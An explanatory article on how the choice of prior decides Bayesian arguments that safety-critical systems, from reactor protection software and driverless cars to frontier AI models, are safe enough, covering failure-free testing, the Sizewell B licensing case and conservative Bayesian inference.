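# Whose prior counts in Bayesian arguments that an AI system is safe enough

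## What a prior is and why it can decide a safety claim

A Bayesian safety argument is a calculation of the probability that a system is safe enough. The person making it starts with a belief about the system, formed before testing, and revises it using a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as test results come in. Engineers developed these arguments for the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Researchers later applied them to driverless cars, and people who assess the most capable AI models have since adopted parts of the reasoning.

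The prior is the starting belief, and the posterior is the revised belief. If a system fails fairly often, the choice of prior soon stops mattering, because the failures show how reliable the system is. But when failures are very rare and the tests few, two people can see the same failure-free test record and reach opposite conclusions about whether the system is safe enough, only because their priors differ.

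Such a calculation is usually part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The developer typically writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The system is treated as unsafe until the argument is convincing. A list of passed tests is therefore not enough without an explanation of why they justify the conclusion.

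### Demands, miles and independent trials

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the software-based primary protection system of a real nuclear reactor. The software takes no visible action until sensor readings indicate that a shutdown is needed. Each such occasion is called a demand, and the system's reliability is measured by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails the next time it has to act. The design requirement was a pfd of 1 in 1,000, which was modest because the reactor had other defences, above all a simple secondary system without software. The utility could simulate realistic demands, and the parties agreed on a test of 5,000 of them with no failures allowed.

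A car operates continuously rather than on demand, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the fatality rate per mile (pfm), which is the chance of a fatal event in one mile of driving.

The same simple model works for both cases. It treats every demand, or every mile, as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of failure, x. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − x)ⁿ. This is the likelihood of a clean record, meaning the probability of the observed data if the failure rate is x. With r failures in n trials, the likelihood is proportional to xʳ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

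The model is fairly easy to defend for the reactor, because real demands are far apart and the plant restarts in between. It fits cars less well because developers keep updating them, though Zhao and colleagues think it is an acceptable approximation in many practical settings. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) also assume independence, with tasks drawn from a fixed distribution of real use. They warn that AI agents, unlike small self-contained programs, may fail in ways testers cannot anticipate.

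The inference from failure-free trials depends heavily on the assumption that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study a model in which failures can cluster. At its extreme, every trial has the same result as the one before it. The likelihood of n successes in a row is then 1 − x, where x is the probability of failure on demand (pfd). This is also the likelihood of a single success, so 1,000 successes in a row give the assessor no more information than one. Real software isn't thought to behave quite like this, but Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They have the assessor state a prior doubt about independence as well as a prior about the pfd.

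### Two meanings of 95% confidence

Suppose a system has handled 1,000 demands without failure, and its developer claims that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 1,000 (the claimed bound, p). How much confidence in that claim does the record support?

In classical statistics, the answer depends on how likely an unacceptable system would be to pass the test. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this test with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.37, and a worse system would pass less often. The classical confidence in the claim is one minus that probability, about 63%. For 95% confidence, a system at the bound must have at most a 5% chance of passing, which requires 2,995 demands without a failure. (A common rule of thumb, three divided by the bound, gives 3,000.) For 99% confidence the number is 4,603, which is where the reactor's 5,000 came from.

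The Bayesian figure, by contrast, is the probability that the claim is true, given the record. Zhao and colleagues call the two notions of confidence "radically different", yet decision-makers use thresholds of both kinds as if they meant the same thing.

A test can give 95% classical confidence in a safety claim even when far fewer than 95% of the systems that pass it meet the claim. Suppose a regulator receives 100 systems, each claimed to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 1 in 1,000. Ten have a pfd of 1 in 10,000, and 90 have a pfd just above 1 in 1,000. Each system faces 2,995 demands and passes if it never fails. About 7 of the 10 good systems pass, and so do 4 or 5 of the 90 bad ones. Every system that passes has 95% classical confidence behind it, but more than a third of them do not meet the claim. The classical calculation is correct, but it does not measure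 the share of good systems among those that pass. Calculating that share requires knowing or assuming how many systems were good to begin with, and that assumption is the prior.

Classical confidence also depends on how the testers decide when to stop. Littlewood and Wright point out that if a utility keeps repeating a test of 4,603 demands, the system will eventually pass, however bad it is. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the chance of meeting a kind of failure not yet seen in a way that stays valid however often the developer looks at the results. In Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian calculation, only the total numbers of demands and failures matter, so repeating the test gives no advantage if the tester counts every attempt.

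### One clean record, several verdicts

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior weight of each possible failure rate by the likelihood of the data at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to one. The calculations below apply this to the same 1,000 clean demands and change only the prior.

Under the uniform prior, every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After 1,000 successes, the posterior probability that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰¹, or about 63%, which almost matches the classical answer. Littlewood and Wright prove that with this prior the Bayesian test is always exactly one demand shorter than the classical one. For 99% confidence in the same bound, it takes 4,602 demands instead of 4,603. They call the uniform prior an "ignorance" prior, for use when the observer, such as a regulator, has no information about the system or its development to build a better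 one from.

The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives a failure rate x a weight proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), so rates near 0 and near 1 get the most weight. Its advantage is that the conclusions are the same whether one measures failure as a probability or as odds. Zhao and colleagues include it in their comparisons because regulatory guidance suggests it. On the 1,000 clean demands, it gives about 84%.

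Two standard ways of claiming to know nothing therefore give the claim probabilities that differ by 21 percentage points after the test. Neither prior expresses ignorance in the everyday sense. The uniform prior puts half its weight on systems that fail more often than they work and only 0.1% on the claim, compared with about 2% under the Jeffreys prior. Someone else might claim not to know the failure rate's order of magnitude and spread belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one. That prior gives the claim a probability of 50% before the test and about 97% after it.

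*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a uniform prior for the error bars on small tests of language models, with a classical interval as the alternative. The supporting simulations drew each model's true accuracy from a uniform distribution, so a method that assumes a uniform distribution was bound to do well on average. That assumption seems reasonable for accuracy scores, which can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 100%, but it is much less reasonable for a failure rate that everyone expects to be tiny.

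Now take two assessors who do have views. To keep the arithmetic short, each of them considers only two possibilities. Either the developers met their engineering goal, ε, a pfd of 1 in 10,000, or they missed it and the pfd is just above 1 in 1,000. The probability that an assessor gives to the goal before testing is the prior confidence, θ. The posterior confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

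A system that met the goal would survive 1,000 demands with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, while one just above the bound would survive them with probability about 0.368.

The doubtful assessor has θ = 10%. The two products are 0.10 × 0.905 = 0.0905 and 0.90 × 0.368 = 0.331, and 0.0905 ÷ (0.0905 + 0.331) is about 21%.

The confident assessor has θ = 90%, so the products are 0.90 × 0.905 = 0.814 and 0.10 × 0.368 = 0.0368. Dividing the first by their sum, 0.814 ÷ (0.814 + 0.0368), gives about 96%.

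If approval requires a 95% probability that the system is good, the confident assessor approves it and the doubtful one is far from doing so. They agree about the data. The clean record has a probability of 0.905 if the system is good and 0.368 if it is bad, so both assessors multiply their odds by the same ratio, about 2.5. That ratio is too small to bring their probabilities close together when one starts at odds of 9 to 1 and the other at 1 to 9.

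The doubtful assessor began with 10% on the claim and the uniform prior with only 0.1%, yet the uniform prior finished far higher, at 63% against 21%. This happened because most of the uniform prior's doubt was on very unreliable systems, which 1,000 clean demands rule out almost entirely. The doubtful assessor's doubt, however, was all just beyond the bound, where a system still passes all 1,000 demands more than a third of the time. A prior can therefore look very pessimistic and still be favourable to the claim. For this reason, some assessors look instead for the least favourable prior, the one that supports the claim least within their stated beliefs.

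### How the prior loses its influence

More testing brings people with different priors closer to agreement. The table shows each person's posterior confidence that the pfd is no higher than 1 in 1,000, assuming no failures at any stage of testing.

| Prior | Before testing | 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 5,000 demands | 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 63% | 95% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
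| Jeffreys | 2% | 84% | 98.6% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Doubtful assessor | 10% | 21% | 62% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Confident assessor | 90% | 96% | 99.3% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The confident assessor reaches 95% confidence after 830 demands without a failure, but the doubtful one needs 5,710. By 10,000 demands, their disagreement no longer matters.

The choice of prior usually matters less after several failures in testing than after none. After r failures in n demands, the average probability of failure on demand is (1 + r)/(2 + n) under the uniform prior and (0.5 + r)/(1 + n) under the Jeffreys prior. After a long test with no failures, the uniform estimate is about twice the Jeffreys estimate, and further testing without failures barely changes that ratio. With ten failures, the gap is only around 5%. However, more data can't resolve every disagreement about the prior. If an assessor gives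 some failure rate a prior probability of zero, its posterior probability will also be zero, whatever the test results.

Safety claims seldom reach the point where the data outweigh the prior, partly because nobody lets failures accumulate. In the reactor case, the regulator would not license software with a known fault, so each failure led to a repair, and the regulator then counted only failure-free operation since that repair. Littlewood and Wright thought this too lenient after an early failure, because such a failure is some evidence that the system is poor. Under their rule for 99% confidence, with a uniform prior, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the number of failure-free demands required next from 4,602 to 5,635. Under either rule, the assessor still certifies a system on the basis of a failure-free run.

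The other obstacle is the number of trials needed, which grows in proportion as the claimed bound on the failure probability shrinks. Supporting a bound of 1 in a million with 95% classical confidence takes about three million trials without a failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a record may contain no failures, conclusions become "seriously sensitive" to the assumptions the assessor made to write down a complete prior.

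In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much AI safety tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, can shift the odds between two harm rates. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench, the odds that its harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than half that are multiplied by 0.77. Someone who began at 50–50 would move only to about 56% for the lower rate. Even 100,000 prompts with no harmful output cannot shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

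Kaur argues that such tests can still be useful. When the question is whether the harm rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. A more discriminating method also helps. In Kaur's invented example, an attack would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed attack cuts the odds that a model is risky by a factor of nine. These results assume roughly independent trials and a known success rate against each kind of model. The second assumption looks especially hard to meet for rare catastrophic harms, so conclusions about them still depend mostly on the prior.

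### Three senses of "whose prior"

Asking whose prior an argument uses may mean asking who stated that prior. In Littlewood and Wright's account, the observer, who might be a regulator, chooses the numbers. In a safety case, the developer writes the argument and so chooses the prior unless someone objects. The confident and doubtful assessors could easily be a company and its regulator, who reach 96% and 21% from the same test report.

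A prior is supposed to rest on evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists the usual grounds: successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process, including the team's expertise. It adds that a cautious assessor may state only the parts of a prior for which the evidence is strong. Zhao and colleagues would start from the fraction of similar systems that, after similar verification, turned out to be free of safety faults, though somebody has to decide which systems count as similar. The developer is likely to hold much of this evidence, so a regulator can state a prior in its own name and still be relying on the developer's evidence for it.

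Buhl and colleagues define the risks that a frontier AI safety case should address as significant harm to large groups of people, excluding legal, financial and reputational risks to the company. If the prior is wrong, people in those groups could be hurt, though they will rarely have had any say in it.

Zhao and colleagues describe a company whose car has driven a long way without a fatality before someone dies. The company finds no design fault, keeps its prior, attributes the death to bad luck and asks to go on testing. The two-point example shows how a confident prior could support that request. If the system fails on demand 1,001, the doubtful assessor's confidence in the claim drops to about 3%, but the confident assessor's is still 69%, and another 2,387 demands without failure would bring it back to 95%. Reactor software can face those demands in a simulator, but a car company that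 wants more miles on public roads is asking other road users to share a risk that looks small under its own prior.

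## The 1990s: why testing alone could not prove very high reliability

A test of a few thousand demands could show that the reactor's software met its target of 1 failure in 1,000. Other industries set targets that no feasible test could confirm. The best-known target, less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight (10⁻⁹ per hour), comes from US aviation guidance cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). For a processor in urban trains, the limit was one dangerous failure in a trillion hours.

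These numbers are more reasonable than they may seem. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a critical system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life, and each aircraft carries many such systems. The aviation guidance formally left software faults out of its target. Littlewood and Strigini reply that if the target came from analysing the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

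### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten. One failure is also weak evidence. A test that rarely rejects a good system or accepts one ten times worse must run until there are about three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

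Even if a system never fails during testing, showing with 95% classical confidence that its failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one copy. This follows from the rule of thumb that the required number of failure-free hours is three divided by the bound on the hourly failure rate.

Running the tests faster than real time helps if the system rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so it needs the full 1.14 million years.

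Engineers hoped to do better by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. For one program, the curve implied that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

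Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. In the best-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

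No experiment could confirm independence at the level the targets require. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, yet the system would be over 300 times less reliable than independence implies. Butler and Finelli call this "a terrible bind" because engineers must either relax the requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment.

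### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked how strongly a failure-free record supports the claim that a program is reliable. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, the likelihood of that record is e^(−λt₀).

Their prior treats every positive value of λ as equally likely. It is "improper", meaning that its total weight is infinite, because λ has no upper limit. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling nevertheless gives a proper posterior, t₀e^(−λt₀). If λ were known, the chance of surviving a further t hours would be e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

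∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is exactly one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An observer who has no other belief about the program and wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch it run that long without failing.

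The result for separate demands is almost the same. Under the uniform prior, after n clean demands, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). In the earlier example of 1,000 clean demands, that chance is 50.02%, although the same prior and record give 63% confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that one can quibble about how to represent ignorance. The Jeffreys prior for a rate gives λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ. It raises the chance that the system will survive for another period as long as the test from 50% to 71%, and the period it has an even chance of surviving from one test length to three. That factor of three makes little difference when the shortfall is a factor of a thousand or a million. A prior spread evenly over the orders of magnitude of λ, with no lower limit, gives no prediction, because the posterior still has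 infinite weight after a test without failures.

### The first Bayesian formulas

Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, had already put prior assumptions into the estimate. Their formulas combine the results of random testing with information about the inputs and with assumptions about the program's failure probability. The convenient way to express such assumptions is a Beta prior. It has two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like a record of earlier tests with a failures and b successes. After n more tests without failure, the average pfd is

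a ÷ (a + b + n).

With the uniform prior (a = b = 1), 10,000 clean tests bring the estimate down to 1 in 10,002. If the developer needs an estimate of 1 in a million from the same tests and keeps a = 1, then a + b must be 990,000. The estimate before testing must therefore already be 1 in 990,000, and the tests lower it by 1%.

Littlewood and Wright used Beta priors to decide when a test may stop. They point out a weakness in their rule based on a bound for the pfd. Someone who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 still doesn't know how likely the system is to get through a year's demands without failing, because the remaining 1% could include any higher value, up to certain failure. They prefer to require a given probability of no failures in a stated number of future demands.

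Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands give an 82% chance (4,603 ÷ 5,603) that the next 1,000 will also be clean. Suppose instead that the system fails on the last of the 4,602 demands and the engineers repair the fault. The rule based on the bound then requires only 2,033 more clean demands. The rule based on prediction requires 5,079 to restore the 82% chance, more than in the original test. Littlewood and Wright regard this as suitably conservative, since a failed test always leads to a longer one. They admit that their model assumes that a repair does not make the software worse, and a bad repair could make it much worse.

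### The dilemma of the strong prior

A prior expressing ignorance could not support the extreme targets, so anyone who believed a system had met them must have had other reasons. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong the prior belief has to be. In their example, the assessor has seen the system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failure. They use a gamma prior with parameters a and b, the counterpart for failure rates of the Beta prior for probabilities. Before the test, the chance of surviving t hours is [b/(b + t)]ᵃ. After the test, b + 1,000 replaces b.

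Each prior in the table reaches the required 50%. The first two are Littlewood and Strigini's examples, and the third comes from the same formula.

| Prior | Chance of lasting 1,000 hours, before the test | Chance of lasting a million hours, before the test | Chance of lasting another million hours, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 332,333 | 99.8% | 49.9% | 50% |
| a = 0.11, b = 837 | 92% | 46% | 50% |
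| a = 0.1003, b = 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that to believe in a million-hour system after 1,000 hours of testing, one must have believed in it from the start. Their two examples support this, but the last row shows that the conclusion is slightly too strong. In that row, the test doubles the assessor's confidence. Under this prior, the system will probably fail within 1,000 hours, but if it doesn't, it has an even chance of lasting a million more. The prior gives little weight to systems of middling reliability, which would pass the test but fail some time afterwards.

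A more exact version of the dilemma holds for every prior. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another million is the prior chance of surviving 1,001,000 hours divided by the prior chance of surviving 1,000. To finish with 99% confidence, the assessor must therefore believe before the test that a system that passes has a 99% chance of surviving another million hours. The test can rule out only systems that would fail within 1,000 hours. The assessor must use other evidence to rule out systems that would fail in the next million or, as later researchers proposed, assume the worst prior that the evidence allows.

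### What could justify such a prior

Developers often cite their development method as evidence that a product is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past use of a method as a trial that either produced a sufficiently reliable product or did not, and they begin with a uniform prior on the method's success rate. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes with no failures give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98. Few methods had such a record, because a product counts as a success only if it has been shown to meet the extreme reliability target, and showing that was the original difficulty.

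In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that this evidence had hardly improved. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends stricter practices for more critical software, but its users still could not agree on what reliability a developer may claim for following them.

One argument for relying on the record of similar products is that some complex software has worked extremely well. Telephone exchanges in the American Bell system reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire system, which controls an aircraft electronically, and they find no accepted measure of similarity. In the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations'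 *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), a British study group also objects that a new system usually has unique features and that its developers have probably changed their process since they built the earlier ones. Even identical code can fail in a new setting. The Ariane 5 rocket failed when software reused from Ariane 4 met launch conditions it was not designed for.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for stronger evidence than testing provides. The first was that a proof may contain a mistake, and discovering the mistake would not reveal whether the failure rate is high or low. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. Their more basic objection was that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings,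 and that description may not match the world. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also argued that proofs and good practice are evidence that the software may contain no faults, which is different from claiming that its failure rate is below a given number. An assessor could express this by putting some prior probability on a failure rate of exactly zero.

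A developer can combine these grounds, for instance by basing the prior on a method's record and then updating it on a long failure-free test. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this is better than starting from ignorance, but they expect no dramatic gain, because a prior with reasonable support is modest.

How far this rules out numerical claims depends on the system. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini likewise deny ever setting a universal limit. By 2011, faster computers had allowed much longer simulated tests. Doubts then shifted to whether the simulator was realistic and whether testers could correctly recognise a failure.

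Aviation certifiers chose not to require a numerical estimate of the probability of software errors. According to their software guidance, the available methods could not provide one with enough confidence, so the guidance set out good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that certifiers still required extreme reliability but approved systems by methods that could not show they had achieved it. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority conceded that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

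### A regulator's judgement at Sizewell B

The British nuclear regulator faced the same evidence at the Sizewell B power station, but it kept a numerical reliability claim and limited how strong that claim could be. Sizewell B appears to be the reactor that Littlewood and Wright describe, whose primary system had a target probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. The hard-wired secondary system had a target of 1 in 10,000. If the two failed independently, both would fail on about one demand in ten million, the requirement Littlewood and Strigini quote for the whole protection system.

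The test equipment took about five minutes per demand. At that speed, the 4,600 failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence in the primary system's target take 16 days. Showing that the probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 10,000 would take 160 days, and testing the combined figure directly would take more than 400 years.

In October 1991 a minister told the UK Parliament, in the exchange *Sizewell B*, that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. According to the study group's report, the inspectorate held that neither analysis nor testing could yet put a number on software reliability, so it judged such cases by a "special case procedure". The operator had to show, among other things, that it had followed international standards, that the software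 could be traced back to correct requirements, and that independent assessors had examined the finished product. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one such examination, which used static analysis, the study of code without running it.

In 1991 the inspectorate judged that software which fully met the procedure could be treated as having a pfd below 1 in 10,000. It thought that demonstrating 1 in 100,000 was impracticable, partly because formal methods were not ready for industrial use. The inspectorate could not calculate how much each measure reduced the risk, and based the figure on accepted practice and engineering judgement. This judgement served as a prior. The regulator chose its strength, and much of the evidence came from the operator.

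The primary system needed a failure probability of only 1 in 1,000, so the regulator's judgement could be wrong by a factor of ten without the system missing its target. Judgement also limited the reliability claimed for the hardware and software together. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) attributes this limit to the rates assigned to common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once, rather than to the assessed rates of random failure. The primary system ran identical software in four channels, so a single design fault could affect all of them.

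Littlewood and Wright report that the regulator licensed the system on qualitative arguments, and that the operator separately volunteered the 5,000-demand test. By 2011, the protection system for the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, was required to have a pfd of one in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the combined figure for Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini found this discouraging because the ability to check such claims had not improved as much.

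## From 2011: conservative Bayesian inference and the least favourable prior

The original requirement for the primary protection system at Sizewell B was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts in the nuclear industry could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the plant's safety case then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage the assessors seem to have reasoned that, because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as true.

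Bishop and colleagues asked whether such reasoning is ever valid. To answer this, they introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. Here the assessor states one belief, a prior confidence θ that the pfd is at or below an engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit this belief. The assessor finds the one that supports the safety claim least, called the least favourable prior, and reports the result it gives.

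Conservative Bayesian inference requires little of assessors partly because people are bad at supplying more. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that experts judge probabilities well mainly where they predict often and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and almost never learns the true pfd of a reliable one.

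### A cautious figure for the next demand

Bishop and colleagues looked first at the expected pfd, which is the assessor's overall probability that the system will fail on the next demand. Before any testing, the least favourable prior puts the weight θ exactly at ε and the remaining weight, 1 − θ, on a system that always fails. The expected pfd is then

θε + (1 − θ).

With 99% confidence in a goal of 1 in 10,000, this comes to slightly more than 1 in 100. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000. The Sizewell shortcut therefore works only for someone who is already nearly certain, because the 1% of doubt matters far more than the strictness of the goal.

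Testing helps quickly. A single success rules out a system that always fails, so the doubtful weight must move to a lower pfd. The worst case puts it at an intermediate pfd, because a very unreliable system would probably have failed the test and a fairly reliable one adds little to the expected pfd. The table gives Bishop and colleagues' results for a goal of 1 in 2,000, or 5 failures per 10,000 demands.

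| Failure-free demands | Worst expected failures per 10,000 demands, θ = 90% | Worst expected failures per 10,000 demands, θ = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,004.5 | 105 |
| 10 | 42.4 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

After 50 demands, an assessor who began with 99% confidence can use a figure only 15% worse than the goal. But neither column falls below 5, however long the test continues.

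### Why the worst case has two points

Safety claims often concern a bound on the failure rate rather than its average. Zhao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for posterior confidence that the failure rate is at most a claimed bound p, where p is less strict than ε. They start with any prior that fits the assessor's statement and make it less favourable in stages.

Each possible failure rate is either at most ε, between ε and p, or above p. Within each of these ranges, a single point can replace the spread of belief without changing the posterior confidence, provided that the likelihood of the data at that point equals the average over the range. The weight on the middle point supports the claim, but the assessor never said that any weight belonged there, so the next stage moves it above p. This leaves two points, one at or below ε with weight θ and one above p with weight 1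 − θ.

The last stage slides each point to the worst place in its range. After n trials without failure, the likelihood is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as the failure rate x rises. The favourable weight therefore helps the claim least at ε. The unfavourable weight does most harm just above p, where a bad system has the best chance of passing the test. The lowest possible confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

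This formula gives the doubtful assessor's 21% and the confident assessor's 96% after 1,000 clean demands. The theorem shows that those figures are the lowest anyone with the same θ and ε could reach, whatever the rest of their prior.

Observing failures can change which prior is least favourable. With k failures in n trials, the likelihood is highest at a failure rate of k/n and falls on both sides, so the observed failures are also improbable if the system is extremely reliable. The least favourable prior may then put the weight θ at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues include this lower limit because a car's tyre or engine can fail however good its software is.

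In the earlier example, the confident assessor still had 69% confidence in the claim after the system failed on demand 1,001, because the assessor had placed the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000. Suppose the assessor had said only that the pfd was 90% likely to be at or below 1 in 10,000, and certainly no lower than 1 in a million. The worst-case confidence after the failure is then 2.4%, and restoring it to 95% takes about 6,660 more failure-free demands instead of 2,387. If the assessor has not excluded a pfd of zero, the worst-case confidence is zero and no later success can raise it.

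### How much testing a prior can replace

The formula for failure-free trials is simpler in terms of odds. The posterior odds on the claim are the prior odds, θ/(1 − θ), multiplied by [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ. To find the length of test needed for a required confidence c, set the posterior odds to c/(1 − c) and take logarithms. When ε and p are small, the logarithm of (1 − ε)/(1 − p) is very nearly p − ε, so

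n ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] ÷ (p − ε).

For 95% confidence and a θ of 90%, this is (2.944 − 2.197) ÷ 0.0009, which gives the confident assessor's 830 demands. Changing the second logarithm to −2.197 gives the doubtful assessor's 5,710. Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation, with miles in place of demands, to work out how far a driverless car must drive.

Prior confidence and testing can thus replace each other at a fixed rate. In this example, a developer who persuades an assessor to raise θ from 50% to 90% needs 2,440 fewer clean demands. An assessor with θ above about 56% needs fewer than the 2,995 demands the classical method requires for 95% confidence, even though CBI assumes the worst about everything the assessor did not specify.

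If θ equals c, the numerator is zero and no testing is needed, because someone who is already 95% sure that the system meets the stricter goal must be at least 95% sure that it meets the weaker claim. The logic is valid, but the whole safety argument then depends on the evidence for θ.

The required test also grows without limit as the claimed bound approaches the engineering goal, because the denominator approaches zero. With a goal of 1 in 10,000, the confident assessor needs about 7,500 clean demands to support a bound of 1 in 5,000 and about 75,000 to support one of 1.1 in 10,000. If the bound equals the goal, the worst-case confidence stays at θ however long the failure-free test runs. For any stricter bound it is zero, because the assessor's statement is consistent with all the favourable weight lying between the bound and the goal.

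Zhao and colleagues consider this a strength, since the assessor gave no grounds for believing anything better. Bishop and colleagues were less comfortable with the equivalent limit in their own results, because they thought a real expert who had seen a very long run of successes would come to believe that the pfd was below almost any figure. The expert could state a second belief about a stricter goal, but people are notoriously poor at judging such small probabilities. Bishop and colleagues thought experts would find it easier to judge the chance that the software contained no relevant faults.

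### Confidence that software has no faults

An engineer might justify a belief that software is fault-free by saying that its function and design are simple and a formal proof covers the critical parts, so there is a fair chance that the developers got it completely right. Someone who thinks the program is too complicated to be fault-free has to argue instead that its faults will hardly ever matter.

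Adding some belief that the pfd is exactly zero removes the limit at ε. In Bishop and colleagues' example, the assessor is 99% sure that the pfd is at most 1 in 2,000. If the assessor puts 90 of those 99 percentage points on a pfd of exactly zero, the worst expected pfd after 1,000 clean demands is about 1 in 31,000. Without that belief, it was slightly worse than 1 in 2,000.

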